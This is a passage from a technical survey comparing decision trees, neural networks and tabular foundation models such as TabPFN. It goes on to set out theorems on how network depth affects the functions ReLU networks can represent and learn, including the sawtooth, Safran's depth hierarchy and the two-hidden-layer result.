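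The three tree methods beat the four networks, two of which were transformers, at every search budget. Most of the gap remained on purely numerical tables, so columns that contain categories, which researchers often blamed, explained only part of it. The ranking of the methods is now out of date. The study's lasting contribution is its experiments on the causes of the gap, in which Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the tables to see which models lost accuracy.

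### Smoothing the training targets

One experiment used the Nadaraya-Watson estimator to replace each training target with an average over nearby rows, which removes fine detail. If a model's accuracy falls after this smoothing, the model had been using that detail.

Even light smoothing greatly reduced the tree methods' accuracy but barely affected the networks'. Grinsztajn and colleagues conclude that the true functions behind these tables are irregular, and that the networks had never learned the irregular parts. They ran this test only on classification tasks with numerical columns.

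Suppose a pension rule makes the right answer jump from 0 to 1 at age 65. A tree needs one question to represent this. A network with two ReLU units can represent it approximately as

(max(0, x) − max(0, x − w)) / w,

where x is the distance past the threshold and w is the width over which the output rises from 0 to 1. If the age column is rescaled so that 20 years count as one unit, a jump within one month requires w = 1/240, and so a factor of 240 somewhere in the weights. The network can express the jump, but training starts from small weights and has a long way to go.

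### Uninformative columns and rotation

Tables often contain columns that have nothing to do with the target. Grinsztajn and colleagues ranked the columns by importance with a random forest and removed the least important first. Boosted trees lost little accuracy after half of the columns were removed. Boosted trees trained on only the removed columns did badly, so most of those columns were uninformative, not just redundant with the columns that were kept.

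The useless columns harmed ordinary networks much more than trees. Removing them narrowed the performance gap, and adding columns of random noise widened it. A tree can ignore a column by never splitting on it, but an ordinary network starts with random weights on every column and has to learn which of those weights to shrink.

Grinsztajn and colleagues traced this weakness to how networks handle rotations of the data. A rotation replaces the columns with mixtures of them, so age and weight could become 0.8·age + 0.6·weight and 0.8·weight − 0.6·age. The distances between rows stay the same and no information is lost, but a test such as "is age above 65?" no longer depends on a single column. The boundary now runs diagonally, and a tree can only approximate it with a staircase of many small splits. An ordinary network can undo the rotation by rotating the weights of its first layer, and its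 random starting weights favour no direction over another. A Gaussian kernel machine with a single width is also unaffected by rotation, since it uses only the distances between rows.

After random rotations, the networks did better than the trees, reversing the earlier order. The ordinary networks were as accurate as before, while all the other models lost accuracy. The trees, unlike the networks, had therefore relied on the assumption that each column means something on its own. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that any learner unaffected by rotation needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Such a learner has to recover the original columns before it can discard any. Consistent with this, rotation did less damage when Grinsztajn and colleagues first removed the less important half of the columns.

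### Why networks fit slow variation first

The smoothing result agrees with an earlier finding about gradient descent. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to fit a sum of ten sine waves in one variable. The waves completed 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1, and the network fitted the slow waves first and the fast ones last.

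The network learned the slow waves first even when the fast waves were much larger. In one version, the height of the waves rose from 0.1 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest. The fastest wave was then a hundred times as steep as the slowest and accounted for far more of the initial error, but the network still learned it later. This tendency to learn slow variation first is called spectral bias.

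Rahaman and colleagues give two reasons why ReLU networks learn slow waves before fast ones. First, the size of a network's weights limits how steep its function can be, and the weights grow only gradually during training. In their experiment, the weights grew as the network learned faster waves. Second, the gradient signal that corrects an error weakens as the error's frequency rises. They also found that slightly changing a trained network's weights at random damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones. Fast variation needs many weights to have the right values together, so only a small share of the possible settings produce it.

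Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of this for very wide networks, whose training resembles learning with a fixed kernel. The error splits into components that each shrink at their own rate, and the simpler components shrink faster when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. If one component shrinks a hundred times as fast as another, the slow one is still at about 95% of its initial size when the fast one has fallen to 1%.

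Whether spectral bias helps depends on whether the fast variation is noise or signal. Rahaman and colleagues added an artificial wave as noise to the labels of handwritten digits. A slow wave clearly worsened the network's best score on clean held-out labels. A fast wave hardly affected that score, because the network learned the true labels before the wave, and stopping at that point gave a good model. In a table with a pension threshold, the fast variation is part of the signal, but the network still learns it last.

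Image classifiers have the bias too, but making them smoother does not always improve their accuracy. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured the bias in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. On CIFAR-10, changes that improved accuracy tended to produce functions that vary faster overall but more slowly near the examples of each class.

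### Learning the activation function

Spectral bias is one form of a wider preference for simple functions, which many researchers consider the main reason networks generalize. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether this preference is always useful. Earlier work had found that the preference depends heavily on the ReLU, so they replaced the ReLU with a curve made of straight segments between about 50 points. The heights of the points are adjustable, so the curve can take almost any shape.

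Teney and colleagues adjusted the heights in two nested loops. The inner loop trains a network from random weights with the curve held fixed. The outer loop then changes the curve so that the trained network does better on examples it was not trained on. Each round uses new starting weights and a new split of the data, so the curve cannot suit only one network. The researchers also measured how complex each trained network was by adding up the rises and falls of its output along straight lines between training examples.

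On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activation functions gave almost no benefit. A search that started from ReLU ended at a slightly rounded version of it, very similar to the GELU function that many networks already use. Researchers had apparently found a nearly optimal choice for this kind of task by trial and error.

The results were different when the network had to output the class of the same images as a single number, for example 7 for a picture of a seven. The output must then jump between values unrelated to how similar the digits look. ReLU networks did much worse than at ordinary classification, learned curves helped clearly, and more complex networks were more accurate.

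Teney and colleagues used 16 of the tabular classification datasets that Grinsztajn and colleagues had collected. Plain networks with one to four hidden layers mostly did worse than boosted trees, as in 2022, but networks with learned curves closed the gap. The best variant learned a separate curve for each input column and sometimes beat the trees. This fits the rotation result, because separate curves tie the network to the original columns. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and ReLU networks did well on those where it was low.

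Learned curves could also steer a network towards different features of an image when several features predict the label, and could remove "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right. The networks in these experiments were small, and Teney and colleagues had to search for a new curve for each dataset. The study shows that the usual bias lowers accuracy on some tasks, but not that any one replacement suits tables in general.

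### TabPFN: a prior written as a data generator

*TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) trains a transformer to predict hidden labels in artificial tables that a program generates at random. The transformer learns its assumptions about tables from this training, so the program defines its prior, which gives higher probability to the kinds of tables the program generates more often.

The three-bit problem, in which four rules fit the six known answers, shows why this works. Suppose a generator draws "at least two 1s" 40% of the time, "exactly two" 10%, "the last bit and at least one other" 20%, "the last bit and exactly one other" 10%, and rules that do not fit the remaining 20%. Each time, it writes a table with the answers for the six inputs and hides the answer for 110. Only the four fitting rules, which make up 80% of draws, can produce the six known answers. The first two, which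 make up 50% of draws, give yes for 110. Among tables with the six known answers, the hidden answer is therefore yes in 50/80, or 62.5%, of cases. The training loss is lowest if the network outputs 62.5% whenever it receives these six answers. This is the Bayesian prediction for this prior, and nobody has to calculate it from a formula.

Real tables need a richer generator. Hollmann and colleagues' program draws a random causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable is a random function of its direct causes plus some noise. To make each row, the program draws new noise and computes every variable from its causes. It uses some variables as columns and another as the target, so a column may be a cause or an effect of the target. It then cuts the target's range at random points to make classes. The program draws small graphs more often than large ones, which builds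 in a preference for simple explanations. Half of the datasets come from random neural networks instead.

The transformer trained on about 9.2 million such datasets (18,000 batches of 512), which took 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Given the labelled rows of a real table and the rows to predict, it produces all the predictions in a single pass, without changing its weights. On 18 numerical datasets with up to 1,000 training rows, it clearly beat boosted trees and matched automatic systems that had an hour to tune and combine many models.

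Hollmann and colleagues also repeated the 2022 experiments on their model, the first TabPFN, and found that it shared some of the weaknesses of ordinary networks. It learned rather smooth functions, because its prior favours simple causal models. Useless columns lowered its accuracy, while the accuracy of boosted trees stayed about the same. Hollmann and colleagues suggested putting more useless columns into the generated tables, which changes the prior without changing the network.

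Later versions used this approach on a larger scale. The second version was trained on about 130 million datasets, according to the overview *TabPFN* (2025). *TabPFN-3* (2026), from Prior Labs, the company that now develops the model, reports that an earlier version did poorly on rapidly oscillating functions. The developers added better oscillating functions to the generator, and the new model handles them well. They also added tables with spatial structure and tables that change over time.

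Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) also changes the inputs. The model receives each number along with its sines and cosines at many frequencies, which makes small differences easier to detect, and the number's rank within its column. Replacing a column by its logarithm changes neither the ranks nor the possible splits of a decision tree, so the ranks give the network an invariance that trees always had.

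The last step of TabPFN-3 classifies a row much as the Nadaraya-Watson estimator does, but the network computes the similarity between rows from what it has learned about tables instead of using a fixed distance. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites work by Koshil and colleagues that explains this whole way of predicting as a nearest-neighbour method with a learned distance.

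### Foundation models against boosted trees

Foundation models like TabPFN, which are trained once and then used for many tasks, have overtaken boosted trees on tables of the size that Grinsztajn and colleagues studied. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets and found that foundation models for small data and some newer ordinary networks matched or beat boosted trees. Frank Hutter, one of TabPFN's designers, co-wrote the benchmark.

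Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on the same benchmark in May 2026. Without any tuning, it won at least 80% of comparisons with each of three leading boosted-tree programs, which had been tuned and combined into ensembles. In September, the strongest variant of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first among 89 methods and won 96% of the data splits against the best method that is not a foundation model. This variant does extra computation for each prediction, and Prior Labs keeps its workings secret. Prior Labs ran both tests itself, and two of TabArena's four maintainers are affiliated with the company.

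Results on large tables conflict. In a test by Prior Labs, its model TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees that had eight hours of tuning. The company chose the 13 datasets, which had 100,000 to a million training rows and at most 200 columns. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested TabPFN-3 on 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows and found that it fell far behind the best tuned conventional models. Four of the study's ten authors are affiliated with Prior Labs, and two others helped build a competing foundation model, TabICLv2, which also fell behind. The study deserves more weight than the company's own test because its result goes against the interests of most of its authors.

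In *Beyond IID*, foundation models were significantly better than every other method on half of all 142 datasets, tied with the best on another 20%, and lost on the remaining 42. The conventional models were tuned using only 25 random settings, so they might have won a few more with more tuning.

### Which synthetic data

If the generator is the prior, changing it should change the quality of the model. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues at the company Lexsi Labs tested this in *Shaping the Prior* (2026). They trained the same small TabPFN-like network separately on 40,000 datasets from each of several generators, with everything else fixed. The table gives the average ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

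| Generator | 21 TabArena datasets | 31 OpenML datasets |
|---|---|---|
| First TabPFN | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL (adds tree-like functions) | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Lexsi: five families of functions, one per dataset | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Lexsi: several families mixed within a dataset | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| Lexsi: one family per dataset, plus missing values, outliers and skewed columns | 0.832 | 0.813 |
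| Lexsi: one family per dataset, plus shifts between training and test rows | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| Lexsi: everything, with gradually rising difficulty | 0.819 | 0.825 |

Variety in the functions mattered most. A generator that combined, for example, tree-like steps and smooth curves in the same dataset produced much better models than one that used a single family at a time. Adding every kind of variation at once did not help further. Bouadi and colleagues think 40,000 datasets were too few for the network to learn from so much variation.

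The first generator can still be useful despite its low scores, since the original TabPFN did well after training on about 230 times as many datasets from it. The scores suggest that a poorer generator needs far more training. Bouadi and colleagues designed five of the eight generators in the table, so their ranking needs an independent test.

Other developers have made their generators more varied. Mitra learns from data generated by a mixture of causal models and tree ensembles, which puts the trees' steps directly into the prior. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes from Mitra and its successors that no single generator is likely to cover all real tables. Another option is to train on real tables. *TabAbax* (2026) cites TabDPT as a model trained this way that is competitive with those trained on synthetic data.

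### Predictions on shifted data

Most benchmarks draw training and test rows at random from the same table. In practice, a bank predicts next year's defaults from past ones, and a hospital may use a model trained on other hospitals' patients. *Beyond IID* includes some datasets whose test rows are later in time than all the training rows, and others whose test rows come from groups, such as hospitals or countries, that do not occur in the training data. Foundation models did worse than tuned conventional models on both. However, the later-in-time datasets also tend to be large, and only the effect of new groups remained significant after controlling for size.

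Prior Labs then changed the generator for TabPFN-3.5 so that it also produces tables whose test rows come from a new group. On datasets with up to 100,000 rows, the model matches the best conventional methods on new groups and later periods. Over all sizes, tuned ensembles of ordinary networks still do better on new groups, later periods and large tables. For some of the grouped data, Prior Labs gave its own models each row's group, which the original procedure does not do, so the scores are not fully comparable.

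Trees extrapolate poorly because their predictions stay constant beyond the last split in a column. A tree trained on house prices up to 2020, for example, cannot continue a rising trend into 2025. The generator for TabPFN-3 includes tasks in which test rows lie outside the range of the training rows, and Prior Labs shows a simple example in which the model extends a pattern beyond its data.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine foundation models on loan repayment, childhood lead exposure and voter turnout. The team works at a university and has no links to the company. In the turnout data, for example, the training rows came from most of the United States and the test rows from the South. Every model did worse on the shifted rows, with average losses in ROC-AUC between 0.003 and 0.060.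 The study included no boosted trees, so it does not show whether they would have lost less.

Loza and colleagues' comparison of models trained on real tables with models trained on synthetic ones is unreliable. They put Google's TabFM in the real-data group, although they describe it as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. They also put TabPFN-3 in that group, although Prior Labs trained it only on synthetic tables.

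## The sawtooth function: what extra layers save

The depth prior, which Bengio and LeCun preferred to smoothness, assumes that the right function is a composition of simpler ones. They describe each level of the composition as a level of abstraction. A learner with this prior might find edges in an image, combine them into shapes and then combine the shapes into objects.

Whether extra layers reduce the number of components needed to represent functions with this structure is a mathematical question, separate from the empirical question of whether useful functions have it. Bengio and LeCun drew their evidence on the mathematical question mostly from computing hardware. The natural circuit for adding two N-bit numbers passes a carry from one pair of bits to the next, so it has about N layers and about N components. A circuit with only two layers of logic gates works like a lookup table, and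 its size can grow exponentially with N. Extra layers help even with linear calculations. Computing the Fourier transform of 1,024 numbers in a single step takes about a million multiplications, but the fast Fourier transform does it in ten steps with about 5,000.

Results about logic gates do not carry over directly to neural networks, because the units are different. Parity needs exponentially many gates in a two-layer circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, but a neural network with one hidden layer can represent it with about as many units as there are bits. Showing that neural networks benefit from depth therefore required finding a function that a shallow ReLU network needs very many units to represent.

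### Folding a line ten times

The simplest such function starts from the triangle map, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. On this interval, two ReLU units compute it:

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2).

The output of t also lies between 0 and 1, so it can be the input of another copy of t. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, studied networks that repeat this step many times. As x moves from 0 to 1/2, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the graph of t(t(x)) forms a complete triangle. As x moves from 1/2 to 1, t(x) falls back to 0, and the graph of t(t(x)) forms a second triangle. Each further copy of t doubles the number of triangles. After k copies, the graph is a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) teeth and 2^k straight pieces.

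For k = 10, the network has ten hidden layers of two units each, with the same few weights in every layer. These 20 units produce a sawtooth with 1,024 straight pieces, which changes slope at 1,023 points between 0 and 1. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can change the slope of the output at only one point, so such a network needs at least 1,023 units to produce the same sawtooth.

The sawtooth also fits the smoothness prior very poorly. Its value alternates between 0 and 1 at the points 0, 1/1024, 2/1024 and so on, so the nearest neighbours of each of these points have the opposite value, as with parity. The graph crosses the height 1/2 exactly 1,024 times. By the limit on crossings from the section on kernel machines, a sum of equally wide Gaussian bumps needs at least 512 bumps to cross it that many times.

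### Counting the pieces

If we add two functions made of straight pieces, the sum bends only where one of them bends, so the numbers of pieces at most add up. If we feed one function into another, the numbers can multiply, because every piece of the inner function can run through all the pieces of the outer one. In a network, a layer of m units can split each existing piece into at most m + 1 pieces, because each unit bends at most once within a piece. A network with l hidden layers of width m therefore has at most (m + 1)^l pieces on a line, a bound that grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with width.

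The table applies this to the sawtooth with 1,024 pieces. The last column comes from folding the line into more than two parts at once. For example, a zigzag with 32 pieces takes 32 units, and feeding it into a copy of itself gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 pieces.

| Hidden layers | Fewest units that the count allows | Units that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 62 | 64 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 |
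| 10 | 10 | 20 |

Here most of the saving comes from the second layer, but further layers help more as the number of teeth grows. A sawtooth with about a million pieces takes about 2,000 units with two hidden layers and no more than 40 with twenty.

Telgarsky also showed that a shallow network with too few units cannot even come close to the sawtooth. Take 1,024 evenly spaced points whose correct answers alternate between no and yes, and let a network answer yes when its output is at least 1/2. A function with p straight pieces crosses the height 1/2 fewer than 2p times, so it divides the line into at most 2p intervals with one answer each. In any interval with three or more points, at least a third of the answers are wrong. For n points, the share of wrong answers is therefore at least (n − 4p)/(3n). A network with one hidden layer of 127 units has at most 128 pieces, so it gets at least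 a sixth of the 1,024 points wrong, while the deep network with 20 units gets them all right.

The best-known version of the theorem is in Telgarsky (2016), *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. For every whole number k, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly. Every network with at most k layers and 2^k units differs from that function by at least 1/64 on average over the unit cube. For k = 10, the deep network has 2,008 layers and 3,012 units, while the networks that cannot match it have up to ten layers and 1,024 units. The deep network needs so many layers because a network with k layers and 2^k units can compute a function with around 2^(k²) linear pieces.

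The theorem also covers the boosted decision trees from the previous section. Boosting adds trees together, so their numbers of steps add rather than multiply, and an ensemble needs about 2^(k³) tree nodes in total to approximate the same function.

### Two hidden layers against one

Telgarsky compared very deep networks with much shallower ones. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that a single extra layer can also make an exponential difference to the width a network needs. For every sufficiently large number of inputs d, they constructed a function with values between −2 and 2 and a probability distribution over inputs. A depth-3 network, which has two hidden layers, computes the function with a width proportional to d^(19/4). A depth-2 network, whatever its weights, has a mean squared error above a fixed constant unless its width grows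 exponentially with d. The result holds for practically every type of unit in use.

The function depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin, so a network with two hidden layers can approximate it easily. The first layer approximates the square of each input variable. The sum of the squares is the squared distance, and the second layer only has to compute a function of that one number.

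With a single hidden layer, each unit's output changes only when the input moves along the direction of that unit's weights. Eldan and Shamir's proof breaks functions down into waves, each with a direction and a frequency, and a single unit contains only waves along its own direction. In the space of all possible waves, a network with w units therefore occupies w lines through the centre, which the input distribution thickens into tubes of fixed radius. Eldan and Shamir chose a function that depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so its waves are spread evenly over all directions. The function also has plenty of high-frequency waves, which lie far from the centre. There, w tubes cover a share of all directions no larger than roughly w·e^(−d), where d is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, e^(−100) is about 4·10^(−44), so no realistic number of units covers a noticeable share.

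This argument depends on every unit varying in only one direction, which is not true of units in a second hidden layer. For ten years, nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had two or more hidden layers.

### One more layer at every depth

In August 2026, Safran's *Every Layer Counts* proved such a gap for every pair of neighbouring depths. For each depth k from 2 upwards and each number of inputs d, Safran constructed a function with values between 0 and 1 and a distribution over inputs. A network of depth k + 1 can compute the function with a width of at most a constant times d⁴, but every network of depth k with a width of up to 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. For 100 inputs, a network of depth 3 therefore needs a width of more than about 3·10^27 to get below that error.

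Each fold of the sawtooth makes two copies of whatever the later layers compute. Safran's construction extends this idea with a layer that makes 2^d copies, where d is the number of inputs. It starts with a tent-shaped function, 1 − |x₁|, on a cube whose sides run from −1 to 1. No linear function approximates it with a mean squared error below 1/12. Safran then places a tiny cube near each of the 2^d corners of a larger cube. One hidden layer maps every tiny cube onto the original cube, so the layers after it compute the same tent on all of them at once. Another such layer copies the copies, so with two inputs, one square becomes four and then sixteen.

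A network with one layer fewer fails on most of the copies. Each unit in its first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. If no boundary crosses a tiny cube, each unit stays either on or off throughout that cube. The first layer's calculation is then linear there, so the next layer could do it instead. The network effectively loses a layer inside the cube and, by the same argument one step earlier, is too shallow to imitate the function from the previous step of the construction.

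The network can therefore do well only on cubes that some boundary crosses. If the tiny cubes sat exactly at the corners, one boundary could cross half of them, just as a plane along one face of an ordinary cube passes through four of its eight corners. Safran shifts each tiny cube slightly, so that no boundary can cross more than d of them. With 20 inputs there are about a million cubes, and each unit in the first layer can deal with at most 20. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that a network of width w has an error of at least

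(1/12)·(1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1),

which is 1/24 or more at the widths in the theorem.

### Two hidden layers are enough for any ReLU function

A shallow network can fail on a function because it is too small or because no network of that depth can compute the function at any size. If an approximation is good enough, size is the only problem, because one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. Mathematicians have known this since the late 1980s. Every ReLU network computes a continuous function with finitely many flat pieces, but networks with one hidden layer cannot compute all such functions exactly. For example, Mukherjee and Basu proved that they cannot compute the maximum of three numbers.

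Research on exact representation has concentrated on the maximum because of a theorem that Wang and Sun proved in 2005. They showed that every continuous function of n variables with finitely many flat pieces is a sum, with plus and minus signs, of maxima of n + 1 linear functions (each with a constant added). So if some number of layers is enough to represent every such maximum, it is also enough to represent every function of n variables that a ReLU network can compute.

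Three units compute the maximum of two numbers:

max(x, y) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + max(0, y − x).

A network can use this to run a knockout tournament, finding the maximum of four numbers in two hidden layers, of eight in three and of 1,024 in ten. In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no network, however wide, can do it in fewer layers. Other researchers proved the conjecture for special cases, including networks whose weights are all whole numbers. Then Bakaev and colleagues disproved the general conjecture with a network that finds the maximum of five numbers in two hidden layers, where the tournament takes three. In August 2026, Wang and Basu's *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* used a computer search to extend this to eight numbers, and other computer-assisted work extended it to twelve.

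In October, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* that two hidden layers can represent exactly every function that any ReLU network computes, for any number of inputs. This disproved the conjecture in general, but it still holds for whole-number weights. Their construction divides by n!, and an earlier theorem implies that any two-layer network for the maximum of n numbers must divide by all the primes up to about √n.

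The proof translates functions into shapes. For every solid with flat faces, there is a function that measures how far the solid extends in each direction x. For the triangle with corners (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), this function is max(x₁, x₂, x₃), because the furthest point in any direction is a corner. In the same way, the maximum of four numbers corresponds to a tetrahedron, and the maximum of n numbers to a simplex, the counterpart with n corners. To compute the maximum, we need to build a simplex out of shapes that a network can produce.

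A network with one hidden layer can produce line segments and sums of segments, such as parallelograms and slanted boxes. A second hidden layer can join a slanted box to a point outside it to make a pyramid. The output layer then adds and subtracts the results. Cutting a solid in two needs no extra layers, because the function of the whole solid equals the sum of the functions of the two parts minus the function of the surface where they meet.

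The tetrahedron shows how this works. If we glue a suitable pyramid with a parallelogram base to one of its faces, the two together form a triangular prism. A prism is the sum of a triangle and a line segment, so

tetrahedron = triangle + segment + shared face − pyramid,

where each name stands for the function of that shape. Two hidden layers can compute every term on the right, since the triangles are maxima of only three numbers. A network with two hidden layers can therefore compute the maximum of four numbers this way.

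The same plan works for more numbers by induction. The pyramids only have to build the simplex up to leftovers of lower dimension, because these correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, which earlier steps have already dealt with. Brunck and colleagues found two ways to do this. The more explicit one uses a pyramid for each choice of one corner, an order for the other corners and a set of marked positions in that order, which makes n!·2^(n−2) pyramids. With the right signs, everything cancels except n! copies of the simplex and leftovers of lower dimension. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the constructions behind the main steps of this proof and translated the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

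The resulting networks are enormous. Zimmermann's simplified version in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) uses 37 units in the first hidden layer and 496,868,850 in the second to find the maximum of eight numbers. The tournament needs 21 units in three hidden layers. Much smaller networks exist in some cases. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives one for six numbers with 17 and 41 units, where Zimmermann's formula gives 22 and 315,872. However, Safran had proved earlier that year, in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026), that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of about d²/8 to find the maximum of d numbers. For 1,024 numbers, that is about 130,800 units in one layer, while the tournament uses 3,069 units in total. The known general constructions are far larger than this lower bound, and the smallest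 possible size could be anywhere between the two.

The August result shows that each extra layer can reduce the size of network needed, and the October result shows that ReLU networks with two hidden layers can compute every function that deeper ones can. One function of d inputs in Safran's August paper illustrates both results. A network of depth 4 computes it with a width proportional to d⁴, while any network of depth 3 that matches it exactly on a cube needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first hidden layer. At the time, nobody knew whether such a depth-3 network existed. Brunck and colleagues' theorem shows that it does, and with 30 inputs its first layer must have at least 17.9 million units.

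### Why the examples are extreme

The functions that show the largest benefits of depth are unlike most functions that people want to learn. A sawtooth with k folds has slopes of 2^k, so it gets steeper as the deep network's advantage grows. With ten folds the slopes are 1,024, and a change of 1/1024 in the input can move the output from 0 to 1. Gradient descent learns such fast variation last (see the section on tabular data).

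The advantage also depends on counting units. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network's size by its weights instead, and by that measure the sawtooth no longer benefits from depth. If we multiply the triangle map by a factor a below 1/2, all its slopes are below 1, and composing it with itself k times gives a·(2a)^(k−1)·t(x), a single triangle that shrinks with every layer. With a = 1/6, each extra layer divides its height by three.

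In Safran's hierarchy, the inputs have an extreme scale. The cubes must be small enough that no boundary crosses too many of them, which makes their size shrink like 2 to the power of −d³ (up to a constant in the exponent). Enlarging everything until the function has gentle slopes moves all the inputs exponentially far from the origin, so rescaling only shifts the extreme factor from the slopes to the distances. Eldan and Shamir's example is milder, because its slopes grow only polynomially with d and most inputs lie at moderate distances, although a small share lies very far out.

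Any example showing that a network with one hidden layer needs far more units than a deeper one must have some unusual feature. Safran cites a theorem by Hsu and colleagues that, when inputs are spread evenly over a cube, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function whose slopes stay below a fixed limit, to any fixed accuracy.

Vardi and Shamir's *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) explains why gentler examples are so hard to find for deeper networks. It connects the problem to threshold circuits, which are networks whose inputs are bits and whose units output only 0 or 1. The paper considers a hypothetical function that small ReLU networks of some fixed depth can approximate but small networks of depth k cannot, where k is at least 4. Under mild conditions on the function and its inputs, finding such a function would also prove that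 some threshold circuits of fixed depth have no small equivalent of depth k − 2. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove that some functions need deep threshold circuits, partly because such results bear on whether P equals NP.

The size of the weights connects network depth to circuit depth. If a network of depth k and polynomial width approximates a function, then so does a network of depth 3k + 3 with polynomial width and no very large weights. Most of the second network's layers form a threshold circuit. If we could always replace that circuit with a shallower one, we could make the whole network shallower too. So a proof that a function needs a deep network also proves that some threshold circuit needs depth.

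For k = 5, such a result would settle the old question of whether deeper threshold circuits can do more than circuits of depth 3. For k of 6 or more, there is a further obstacle, which Razborov and Rudich described in 1997. Most known methods for proving that no small circuit computes a function would also give a test that distinguishes random functions from pseudorandom ones, which are easy to compute but look random. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can apparently compute pseudorandom functions, so a proof of this kind would mean that pseudorandom functions do not exist. Most theorists believe they do.

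The barrier limits what people can prove, and gentle functions that need many layers may well exist. Vardi and Shamir's conditions require almost all inputs to lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, and Safran's theorem avoids the barrier only because its inputs are exponentially far away. The barrier also does not apply when comparing depth 4 with depth 3, so Safran suggests looking there next for a more natural example.

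### How many pieces ordinary networks have

The counting argument gives the largest number of pieces a network can have, and ordinary networks have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted the regions of input space within which every unit stays either on or off, so that the network is linear there. For networks with random weights, N units and n inputs (where N is at least n), they proved that the average number of regions in a cube of unit volume is at most about

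(T·N)^n / n!,

where T is a constant that depends on the network's gradients and biases. For stable networks at the start of training, T does not grow with depth. With one input, the typical number of pieces is thus roughly proportional to the number of units, whether the units are in one layer or in many.

They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions in flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near N²/2, or about 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. During training it dipped slightly, then recovered, and never grew exponentially. Even networks that had to memorize random labels, a task that should reward many regions, ended with about as many as they started with.

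To produce many pieces, a unit has to switch on and off repeatedly as the network's input changes, so the number the unit receives must keep crossing its threshold. In the sawtooth network, that number always swings over the full range from 0 to 1, and the threshold is exactly in the middle. Random weights almost never produce this arrangement, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that gradient descent has difficulty finding it. The next section discusses whether training can find other functions that benefit from depth.

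Depth can also save units when a function has few pieces. The maximum of 1,024 numbers has only 1,024 flat pieces, one for each number that could be the largest, and its slopes never exceed 1. By Safran's bound, a network with two hidden layers needs more than 40 times as many units as the tournament to compute this maximum exactly.

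## Deep quadratic functions: when the benefit of depth can be learned

A small deep network that computes a function is useful only if training can find its weights, and gradient descent can fail to find them. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved that it fails to learn the sawtooth. Ren, Wang and Lee (July 2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, described functions that deep networks can learn with a form of training but that shallow networks of a certain kind cannot closely approximate.

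### Why gradient descent misses the sawtooth

Like Telgarsky, Malach and colleagues treated the sawtooth as a yes/no problem. They split the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^n equal parts and labelled them alternately +1 and −1. A network with about n layers can get every label right. The loss on an input is max(0, 1 − label × output), so a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. For n = 100, any network with ten layers of width 100 has an average loss of at least 0.9999. Malach and colleagues say that shallow networks cannot even weakly approximate this target, meaning that their advantage over always outputting 0 shrinks faster than any inverse power of n.

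The deep network can represent the solution, but the gradient contains almost no information about it. While the outputs stay between −1 and 1, the gradient for a weight is, up to its sign, the average over all inputs of the label times the sensitivity, which is how much the output at that input changes with the weight. At ordinary starting weights, the sensitivity changes gradually from one input to the next. If its slope is at most S, it differs by at most S/2^n between neighbouring intervals. Their labels are opposite, so their contributions almost cancel, and the average is at most S/2^(n+1). For n = 30, that is about S·5·10^(−10). The weights therefore hardly move from one step to the next.

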